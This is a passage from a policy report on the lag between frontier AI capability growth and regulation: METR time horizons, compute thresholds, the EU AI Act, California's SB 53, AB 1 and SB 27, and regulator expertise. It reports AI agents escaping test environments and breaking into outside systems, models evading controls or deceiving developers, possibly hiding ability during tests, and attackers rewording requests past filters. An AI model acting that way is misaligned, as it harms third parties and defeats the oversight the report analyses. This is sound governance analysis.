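The individual time horizons are less certain than the trend. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks in its January set, and in May it warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The November update added longer tasks, but Faisal notes that most of their human times are estimates too.

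In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. This is reassuring for anyone using the trend to measure how far rules lag the technology. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that remains untested.

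Some doublings of the time horizon are also bigger steps than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for an AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

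### Benchmarks and real work

METR's older tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can score, but much real work has neither. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how the company's agents perform on the research its own staff do. The agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). That would put their 50 percent horizon at a few hours at most, compared with a week on METR's tasks.

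The difference is larger at higher reliability. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal figures from OpenAI and Google with estimates extrapolated from METR's chart. At 80 percent success, the internal horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew between June and October much more slowly than the chart would predict. The comparison converts scores on another index into METR's hours, and this conversion may account for part of the difference.

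Two smaller tests support the same conclusion. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. METR asked models to design evaluations for its own research and judged none of the results good enough to use, though Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 came close.

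The figure that matters to a regulator depends on the harm. METR's fast trend is probably the better guide to hacking, because a program can check whether a break-in worked. For harms that depend on sustained judgement in messy settings, regulators may have more time than the chart suggests.

### Releases, and the models behind them

Major developers now release models every two or three months. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 came two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Fable 5.1 came 12 weeks after Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 came 10 weeks after that. METR's log of tested models and its list of those awaiting tests include six models in OpenAI's GPT-5 series between August 2025 and May 2026, or about one every eight weeks. The log is only a rough guide, because METR skips some models and needs at least a week or two to test each one. Counting releases also doesn't distinguish minor revisions from new generations.

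Public releases understate how far the technology has advanced, but nobody outside the companies has measured the gap. Mills's article relies on unnamed sources for its claim that the gap is large, and it doesn't give the size as a test score or a number of months.

A much smaller estimate comes from *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), in which a reader analyzes a chart in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's assessment concluded that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from it. Two unnamed internal models on the chart shared dates with public ones and differed from them by 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the chart's trend of 29 points a year. This is weak evidence about the gap Mills describes, because dprkay takes each pair to be versions of the same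 underlying model, and the newest internal models may have no public counterpart.

Dates give a firmer minimum for the lag. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview six weeks before its system card appeared. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by about 30 percent in six weeks.

The gap could widen even if companies become more careful. OpenAI told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and people at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. If they hold back releases while training continues at the same pace, a law that applies at release will fall further behind. Anthropic mentioned delaying the pre-training of a recent model to improve security, which slows internal models as well as releases.

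### How long the laws took

The European Union and California make a useful comparison because both now have rules for frontier models and reached them at very different speeds.

| Date | Event | Months since first proposal |
|---|---|---|
| **European Union** | | |
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the AI Act | 0 |
| December 2023 | Negotiators reach a political agreement that covers general-purpose models | 32 |
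| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 40 |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models start to apply | 52 |
| August 2026 | Commission gains power to enforce those duties | 64 |
| December 2027 | First main group of high-risk duties applies, postponed from August 2026 | 80 |
| August 2028 | Second group applies, postponed from August 2027 | 88 |
| **California** | | |
| February 2024 | Legislator introduces SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53 | 0 |
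| September 2024 | Governor vetoes SB 1047 | 7 |
| September 2025 | Governor signs SB 53 | 19 |
| January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect | 23 |

Half of Europe's 64 months came after the negotiators had agreed, so faster bargaining would not have shortened that half. Companies used the time to prepare, and the Commission used it to set up its AI Office. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, then delayed the high-risk duties again, by 16 months for the first group. At its recent pace, Anthropic could release about six more versions of Fable in those 16 months.

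The doubling time turns these months into a measure of how far the technology moved. If a law takes T months and the time horizon doubles every d months, the horizon grows over that time by a factor of

2^(T/d)

The table uses the long-run doubling time of 6.5 months, the 2025 estimate of 4.4 months and the latest figure of 3.6.

| Period | T | d = 6.5 | d = 4.4 | d = 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, proposal to enforcement | 64 | 920 | 24,000 | 225,000 |
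| AI Act, political agreement to enforcement | 32 | 30 | 155 | 474 |
| California, SB 1047 introduced to SB 53 in force | 23 | 12 | 37 | 84 |
| California, veto to SB 53 in force | 15 | 5 | 11 | 18 |
| Postponement of the first high-risk duties | 16 | 6 | 12 | 22 |

The figure of 225,000 does not describe the actual growth, because horizons were not doubling every 3.6 months in 2021. A fairer estimate uses the doubling time for each period: 210 days up to the end of 2023, 185 days in 2024, 135 days in 2025 and 3.6 months in 2026. That gives a little over 11 doublings between the proposal and enforcement, or growth of about 2,500 times.

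Even this is much less precise than it looks, because T/d is an exponent. Changing d by 10 percent, the most that ErnestScribbler found, moves the 920 in the first row to anywhere from about 500 to 2,000. The ranking of the laws is far more reliable than the multiples.

The estimated growth depends as much on the starting date as on the rate. The 2021 proposal did not define general-purpose AI, so it makes little sense to date the rules for such models from then. The horizon grew about a hundredfold between the political agreement and the point when the Commission could enforce those rules, again using each year's own rate. In California, SB 53 took effect only about three months after the governor signed it, enough time for growth of about 60 percent at the 2025 rate. California was quick partly because its legislators had already debated SB 1047 and could draw on a report the governor had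 requested.

### Why compute thresholds age

A law can also go out of date after it takes effect, especially if it contains a technical number such as a training compute threshold. Training compute is a stand-in for what a model can do, and the relation between the two keeps changing.

One cause is that training methods improve, so developers need less compute to reach a given level of ability. If the requirement halved every year, for example, a model that needed 10²⁵ FLOP when legislators chose that threshold would need about 1.3 × 10²⁴ three years later. It would be just as capable but would no longer trigger the duty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

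Post-training has a similar effect. According to the same paper, fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used in pre-training. A developer can therefore change a model's abilities considerably while barely changing the total compute counted under the law.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one, separates ability from compute more completely. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) explains that the small model can match much of the large one's performance and run on privately controlled hardware. The large model's training may have used ten times the legal compute threshold, but the small model can fall well below that threshold if the law counts only the compute used to train it.

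The last cause is inference, the computation a model does when it is used. A model can use more of it by writing out a longer chain of reasoning, or by producing many answers and keeping the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that an ability which takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in one that computes for longer on each question. None of the threshold laws it surveys imposes a duty tied to inference.

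*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that a model at the level of GPT-4 might not benefit from most of a 100,000-fold increase in inference computation, because performance levels off until researchers find better ways to use it. But researchers are finding these quickly, so a model's distance below a threshold is a less and less reliable guide to how capable it could become.

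Legislators could try to count inference as well. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* proposes a weighted sum of logarithms, which its authors call imperfect:

score = a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)

If training and inference compute were weighted equally, a model trained with a tenth of the compute would get the same score by using ten times as much at inference. Such a score is hard to write into law because training compute is fixed by the time of release, while inference compute depends on the customer and the question. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests the simpler fix of keeping the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and adding a lower one, perhaps 10²⁴, for models whose post-training lets them benefit from heavy inference.

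### How many models each threshold covers

Thresholds also become outdated by covering more models than legislators had in mind. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites estimates that in April 2025 about 30 publicly available models exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP, the European threshold, and 2 exceeded 10²⁶, the threshold California later adopted. It then forecasts the totals for the end of 2028.

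| Threshold | April 2025 | End of 2028, median | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | about 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

Kumar and Manning start their forecast from the total compute available for AI, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assign 40 percent of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. They divide this share among models of different sizes in the proportions they found for 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, about 90 percent of training compute went into models within a factor of ten of the largest.

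This forecast could be wrong for several reasons. The underlying database includes only notable models, so it probably misses some, and fewer models will cross the threshold if developers put more of their compute into inference than Kumar and Manning assume. The count also differs from the number any one government would supervise, since it includes models sold only elsewhere and leaves out modified versions that might count separately. Still, an office with enough staff to examine two models would have far too few to examine 80.

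Kumar and Manning also tried a threshold that moves with the technology and covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. The median forecast then stays at 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, which keeps the caseload from growing. But this threshold doesn't address distillation or inference, and it makes a company's duties depend on the size of its rivals' training runs, which the rivals may keep secret.

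### When a lag matters

A hundredfold increase in the length of tasks AI can complete alone does not make existing laws proportionally worse. A ban on fraud applies whether the fraudster's software can work alone for a minute or a week, and courts can apply ordinary negligence law to products that legislators did not anticipate. A delay in making a rule does harm only if something goes wrong in the meantime that the rule would have prevented.

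General duties stay relevant longer because they leave the details to someone else. A requirement to assess serious risks and publish the results still makes sense when the risks change, but a requirement to run a particular test may not. When the European Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025, it cited the lack of finished technical standards, which companies needed in order to comply. The broad duties had been settled for almost two years by then. The drawback of general duties is that companies fill in the details themselves. *Beyond Training* reports the criticism that the AI Act's reliance on "systemic risk" leaves important parts of defining that risk to private actors.

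Legislatures can also delegate updates to their rules. Kumar and Manning note that the EU's AI Office can raise or lower the compute threshold without another 64 months of lawmaking. But officials have to notice that the threshold is out of date before they can change it. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* warns that companies do not always disclose, or even track, the exact compute they used.

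## At which stage the laws apply

A compute threshold determines which models a law covers, but legislators also have to choose when each duty starts. The table sorts the main laws, and two California bills of 7 December 2026, by the stage at which a company has to act. A dash means the stage is not a main focus of the law. The table omits the New York and Illinois laws because they are of the same type as California's SB 53.

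| Law or bill | Training | The company's own use | Release | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notify the Commission of models above 10²⁵ FLOP | Disputed | Documentation, evaluation, risk reduction | Report without undue delay |
| California, SB 53 | Describe security for unreleased models | Send the state summaries of risk assessments | Publish a report at or before release | Report in 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent |
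| China, Interim Measures | Training data examined at filing | Exempt | Security assessment and filing before public launch | Correct and report unlawful content |
| United Kingdom | – | – | Voluntary testing | – |
| California, AB 1 (bill) | State can suspend training in an emergency | Assess risk before use; evaluators inside the company | Assess risk before release | Report in 24 hours, or one hour if lives are in danger |
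| California, SB 27 (bill) | Cap on computing power for AI research | Waiting period before a new model can do AI research | – | – |

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act's main duties for general-purpose models apply only if a company places a model on the EU market, which means supplying it there for the first time, for payment or free. They apply wherever the company has its headquarters, as Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The company must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, inform businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

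Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm from a model's most advanced abilities. The Act presumes that a model has this risk if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk. The developer of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, protect it against theft, and report serious incidents.

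Notification starts earlier, because a developer has two weeks to tell the Commission that a model has crossed the threshold or will cross it. Developers can usually work out whether a model will cross the threshold before training begins, so the Commission may learn about a model months before the public does, though it learns little beyond the model's size.

A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills in the details. Developers who sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act, and those who don't must show this another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories agree to write a safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and to assess the model at set points during its development. They send a report on the model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that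 supervises these companies, by the time the model goes on the market.

The Code also replaces "without undue delay" with deadlines for reporting incidents. Companies have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach (including a model copying its own weights to an outside computer), ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties for these models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw the model. It can also impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan points out that a company can be fined merely for refusing an information request. Stan also reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. How much it can do then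 depends on how widely the courts read an exemption for research.

### Whether the research exemption covers testing inside a company

The Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models that companies use for research or prototyping before release. These exclusions are reasonable for most software, since an unfinished prototype seldom hurts anyone outside the company developing it. In summer 2026, though, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes in this way.

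Some lawyers think it does not. They argue that the exemption puts testing out of the Commission's reach (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). The wording gives them a good deal of support, since the exemption mentions testing by name and both companies' incidents happened during tests. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines this as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. The companies had not meant their agents to leave the test environment, and an escape does not obviously turn a laboratory test into a real-world one. Courts also tend to interpret rules that carry large fines narrowly, because companies need to know in advance what the law forbids.

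The opposing view appears in Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, which relays a Bloomberg report that, according to people familiar with the matter, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This view also has support in the text, since the duty to assess systemic risks covers risks from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. If everything before release were exempt, the mention of development would have little effect, and it would be odd to make companies notify the Commission about models they are still training. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a model's life cycle as starting with the large pre-training run.

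It may be possible to reconcile these provisions by having the duties take effect at release but also cover the model's earlier development. A company that launched a model in September would then have to show that it had properly assessed the risks of testing it in July. This seems the most natural compromise, and it would let the Commission act on many incidents, but only once the model was on sale.

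It would not help with a model that the company never sells. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles, excludes a company's own model from the duties when the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The Commission could argue that a model which writes the training data for a commercial product is essential to that product. A developer could reply that customers never interact with the model. The answer will matter a great deal if companies respond to safety concerns by keeping their strongest models in-house.

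The planned EU cases may be the first to test these arguments. Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies and could open them that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. According to Stanciuc, the Commission wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU. Opening formal proceedings would not establish that either company broke the law, and the companies could challenge a fine in court. The proceedings would open at least five months after the break-in at Hugging Face, so the Commission would be using a partly anticipatory law to react to past harm.

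### California's SB 53

California's law, SB 53, is clearer than the European one about internal use. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company protects the weights of unreleased models and how it reviews risks before releasing a model or using it extensively internally. It must also address the possibility that a model used internally will get around the company's oversight.

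The law sets no particular standards, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators. The company decides what the framework requires, so a company that promises little has little to comply with. The law also covers only catastrophic risks, meaning foreseeable risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human supervision, or a model evading control.

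A developer must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new or substantially changed frontier model. Large developers include summaries of their risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved. Smaller frontier developers must also publish a basic report. MultiState's *California's Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* traces the requirement for smaller developers to Governor Gavin Newsom's veto of the earlier bill, SB 1047, which he had criticised for ignoring the risks from small developers.

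When a large developer uses frontier models internally, it must instead send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use. Summaries are due every three months unless the company proposes another reasonable schedule. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), a digest of the bill, adds that they are confidential and exempt from public-records requests. On a quarterly schedule, a model like Mythos Preview could enter internal use and reach its first customers before the state received a summary about it.

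Companies have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Three of the law's four categories of critical safety incident require that harm has already occurred: theft of a model's weights that results in death or injury, loss of control of a model that results in death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

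A break-in that exposes data but injures nobody could fit only the last category, and a company might well dispute that it does. *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026), from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's office, states that it is unclear whether any incident in the past year, including the attack on Hugging Face, met the threshold. Much of the public information about these incidents comes from what the companies chose to report.

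An earlier version of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030, but legislators removed that duty shortly before passing the bill. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, other late changes raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million and removed the attorney general's proposed power to adjust which developers the law covers. Instead, the state's Department of Technology recommends changes each year, so California, unlike the EU, needs new legislation to move its compute threshold.

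### Other states, China and the United Kingdom

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, finds that the California, New York and Illinois laws all centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to AI Law Tracker. It gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee companies. The version the legislature first passed would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated that provision out, and the final text is much closer to California's SB 53. California and New York thus both started with bills that could have led to a finding against a company's safety work, and ended with disclosure requirements.

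China is stricter at release. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most public chatbots. Providers must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities, and they generally wait for clearance before launching.

A technical standard first issued in February 2024 describes the assessment. The company checks at least 4,000 samples of its training data by hand, and at least 96 percent must be acceptable. It also writes at least 2,000 test questions and checks the model's answers to a sample of 1,000, of which at least 90 percent must pass. In a separate test of refusals, the model must decline at least 95 percent of the questions it should decline and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer.

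Chinese officials learn something about the training data from these figures, which Californian officials don't get from SB 53. But the assessment mostly covers banned political content, discrimination and violations of other people's rights, and would be a poor way to find out whether a model can break into computer systems. The Interim Measures also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so a company can use a powerful model internally without filing anything under the Measures.

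The United Kingdom has relied mostly on cooperation. The government promised in July 2024 to put binding requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but had not introduced a bill by the start of 2026. Its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, tests some models before release with the developers' consent. British officials can therefore see some models earlier than European law guarantees. But a developer can refuse, or allow too little time for the tests, without breaking any law.

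### A federal limit on state laws

American states could lose much of their power over model development. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes the draft Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released for discussion. It would create a federal framework and, for three years after enactment, block state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Nobody had formally introduced it in Congress by early December 2026.

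A ban on state rules about model development would mainly restrict anticipatory oversight. States could probably still prosecute fraud or hear injury lawsuits, since those laws do not single out model development, but a duty to assess a model before internal use would clearly be vulnerable. Newsweek notes that such a ban could conflict with California's proposals for testing and controlling development.

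There is a good case for a single national rule. A company trains one model for the whole country, so it would be wasteful for several states to impose different tests on the same training run. The federal government also has classified intelligence about weapons and cyberattacks that states lack. But the value of a single rule depends on what it requires, and Congress has not yet passed a comprehensive one. Three years is also a long time to stop states from correcting a weak federal law. If METR's time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow about a thousandfold over that period.

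A federal rule could replace state rules without a ban on them. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, explains that all three state laws let a developer meet certain duties by complying with a substantially equivalent federal standard. Unlike under a ban, a state could still require more. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove an earlier proposed ban from a budget bill, according to *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office.

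### California's recommendations and AB 1

Officials in California have concluded that disclosure is not enough. In September 2026, Governor Newsom ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites apparent attempts to use AI products to make biological weapons, and AI agents that defeated companies' security measures. The order followed two new laws on outside verifiers and auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405.

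The review's recommendations came out on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state should set baseline standards itself instead of leaving them to companies. Independent testing should cover training, development and deployment. Companies should have verified ways to shut down their models, and the state should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state should also have the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

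AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would turn many of these recommendations into law. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced it on 7 December. The bill would require developers to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk before using it internally, and again before release. They would have to report incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives are in imminent danger. The bill would also expand the definition of an incident to include the kinds of escape that happened in summer 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who supports the bill, explains in *RTFB* that the bill also treats recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk and lowers the compute threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP.

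The strongest duties would apply to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. SB 53 defines a large developer by revenue, so a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing can avoid the law's main duties even if it trains an extremely capable model. Research spending is a better measure when the danger may come from internal use of a model.

A company could quickly meet a duty to assess a model before internal use. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview before staff used it would plausibly count, yet it missed the most concerning behaviours. It is also unclear when "use" begins, because engineers constantly run unfinished models to test them. The duty would be unworkable if it covered every such run, but if it covered none, a company could avoid it by calling a great deal of useful work a test.

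The bill would address such problems by having the state assign embedded evaluators to each large developer. These are independent assessors placed inside the company with continuing access to its work. An evaluator who is present during training and internal use can notice things that a single test would miss, and can ask the engineers what a result means. State assignment also removes a conflict of interest, because an auditor the company chooses may be lenient in order to be hired again.

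American regulators have used similar arrangements in other industries. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at nuclear power plants, and bank supervisors keep examiners at the largest banks. But a 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, led by the finance professor David Beim, found that examiners had become too deferential to the banks they supervised. People who spend every day with a company's staff can come to see things as the staff do, and may hope to work there one day. Partly for this reason, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how many years an inspector can stay at one site, but California might struggle to find enough qualified people to rotate.

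Companies could also object that evaluators increase the risk of leaks, since each one would know valuable secrets. Limiting what evaluators can see would reduce that risk but make them less useful. Johnson (2026), in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits and that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

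Evaluators would advise the Office of Emergency Services, which AB 1 lets issue emergency orders, including orders to suspend a model's training, use or release. A mistaken order would be expensive, but probably less so if it suspended training than if it suspended a product with many customers. Developers could resume a training run from the latest snapshot, losing mainly the time their chips sat idle.

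Mowshowitz expects critics to say that the bill favours big companies, and replies that its meaningful restrictions apply only to frontier developers. His reply is largely convincing as long as the spending threshold holds. The lower compute threshold is more concerning, because far more models exceed it, so the bill's basic duties could reach many more developers than SB 53's do.

### SB 27 and limits on AI research

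Other bills introduced the same day go further than AB 1. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, which Mowshowitz identifies as SB 11. Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, aims to slow the use of AI in AI research. It applies to companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁵ FLOP and spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year.

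Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) examine the bill in *Analyzing SB 27*. They support it and have advised one of its co-sponsors. The bill would limit the share of a company's computing power that goes to frontier AI research, including training, experiments and running research agents. It would also impose a waiting period on new models, starting when the developer last changed the model's weights. During that period, the developer could train the model further, test it, sell access to it or use it for safety work, but could not use it to do frontier AI research. The bill gives neither the percentage for the cap nor the length of the waiting period.

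Suppose a hypothetical company uses 60 percent of its computing power for research and the cap is 40 percent. Complying cuts its research computing by a third at once. If the company's total computing power grows 4.1-fold a year, the rate Kumar and Manning expect for AI as a whole, its research computing returns to the old level in about three and a half months. It then keeps growing at the old rate, three and a half months behind where it would have been. A fixed cap therefore causes a one-off delay. A cap slows growth for longer only if the state keeps lowering it or if the company would otherwise have devoted a growing share of its computing power to research.

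The waiting period has a more lasting effect, because a company's researchers would always be working with older models. With a six-month wait and a time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months, the models available for research could complete tasks only about a third as long as the newest models can. Since every change to the weights restarts the wait, companies would also have a reason to leave a research model unchanged for a while. An unchanged model would be easier to evaluate than the constantly changing internal systems Kwon and Casper describe.

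Lifland and colleagues worry most about the exemption for models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. Training methods are improving so quickly that a new model just under the limit might be better at research than the older, larger models a company could use after a waiting period of several months. A company could then avoid the delay by training small models for research. They recommend removing or revising the exemption. They also point out that startups could do research with a frontier developer's newest model without any delay, and that the results might reach the developer.

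People who favour faster development would object to the bill's whole purpose. A cap on research computing could slow medical or scientific advances that depend on better models, and rivals in other countries would not have to follow it. Even Mowshowitz, who endorses SB 27, would not have supported such a bill a year earlier, for fear that it would be implemented poorly or too aggressively. Some people who like AB 1 have doubts about SB 27's cap. Lifland and colleagues think it may do too little too late. Their quite optimistic estimate is that it could gain about a year.

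The two limits would start on 1 April 2027, which leaves very little time to pass them. White (2026) reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that the legislative session begins in earnest only on 4 January. A California law normally takes effect the January after it passes, and an earlier date requires a two-thirds vote in both houses. Newsom's term also ends on 4 January, so a new governor will decide whether to sign.

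Enforcement would lag behind the limits. Companies would report each month how they divide their computing power between research, safety work and customers, using a measurement method of their choice. Lifland and colleagues note that a company could pick the method and the allocation of chips that make its research share look smallest. The bill does not require independent verification of these reports until October 2028, 18 months after the cap begins, and the regulator has no power to audit them before then.

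## Surveys and staffing data on what regulators know

SB 27 would let companies choose how to measure their own research computing, so California would need staff who can recognise a method that understates the figure. Most of the other duties in these laws also depend on officials with that kind of knowledge.

### What a regulator has to be able to do

The table breaks anticipatory oversight into six tasks.

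| Task | What the official has to work out | Knowledge required |
|---|---|---|
| Set a compute threshold | Which operations count, and what a model just under the line can do | How developers train, distil and run models; chips and data centres |
| Judge a test result | Whether a low score reflects the model or the test | Statistics; ways of drawing out a model's best performance |
| Read a safety framework | What would oblige the company to stop, and who decides | Risk management, legal drafting, the hazard itself |
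| Question a claim about safeguards | Who attacked them, for how long and knowing what | Attack methods, filter design, computer security |
| Investigate an incident | Which person or agent did what, and with whose permission | Logs, access records, preservation of evidence |
| Decide when a changed model needs new tests | Whether new weights, tools or filters alter the risk | Post-training, inference, version records |

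An official can do most of this without knowing how to build a model, just as an auditor doesn't need to know how to run a bank. But the official has to know what the developer could have done differently. Suppose a company promises to pause training if a model gives novices "significant" help with a biological weapon, unless a competitor has already released a similar model. A lawyer would notice the exception, but only a biologist could judge whether the company's test would detect significant help.

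An official learns little from a claim that filters block 99 percent of harmful requests without knowing who wrote the test requests. If staff copied them from an old public list, the developer may have tuned the filters to that list, while a real attacker would keep rewording a request until a version got through.

After an incident, the official needs records of which agent ran a command and with which credentials. If hundreds of agents shared one account, the log may not show which one ran the command, and a log that the agents could edit is poor evidence. The official also has to request the records before the company deletes its routine logs.

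Deciding when to test again is perhaps the least familiar task. The looser limits on vulnerability searches in Fable 5.1, for example, could matter more for cyber risk than many changes to a model's weights. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, suggests that public bodies track how long models can work alone, how they use tools and how much they gain from extra computation during use. If a model crossed a limit officials had set in advance, an independent review or tighter access controls would follow automatically. The article does not test this scheme, and someone would still have to choose the limits.

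No single person has all this knowledge. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) lists ten kinds of technology specialist, including people who have trained large models, experts in protecting model weights, chip specialists and economic forecasters. It also lists lawyers, paralegals and operations staff, whose duties include flagging inconsistencies and missed deadlines in dealings with developers.

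### Questions about one claim

Take an invented sentence from a developer's report: "The model shows no dangerous ability." A competent reader would ask:

- Which abilities did the company test for, and which did it leave out?
- Did it test a version without safeguards? A model that refuses a task can look like a model that is unable to do it.
- What tools, computing power and time did the testers give the model?
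- Did they only write instructions for it, or did they also fine-tune it on similar tasks?
- How many attempts did it get, and did partial success count?
- How well do human experts do on the same test, and novices without the model?
- Could the model have seen the questions in training, or recognised that it was in a test?
- Who ran the test, and were they free to publish a bad result?
- What has the company changed since?

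Suppose the answer about attempts is that the model tried a task 50 times and always failed. If its true chance of success is p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of 50 failures in a row is

(1 − p)⁵⁰

This stays above 5 percent as long as p is below about 5.8 percent, so the true success rate could be nearly 6 percent. At that rate, a user who made 20 attempts would have about a 70 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Fifty attempts at one task can also be less informative than single attempts at 50 different tasks, because a model may fail the same task every time for one fixable reason, such as missing software.

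The statistics are easy to teach, but people outside AI companies and specialist testing teams have a harder time learning how much better a model might do with different instructions, more computation or some fine-tuning. An official who has never tested models in these ways will struggle to judge whether the testers tried hard enough.

Companies can exploit such gaps without saying anything false. *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief by von Knebel for the Canadian AI institute Mila, describes "information capture", in which companies overwhelm a regulator with complex material or share evidence selectively. A regulator that cannot check the material or find another source then depends on the companies it oversees.

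### Staff, budgets and pay

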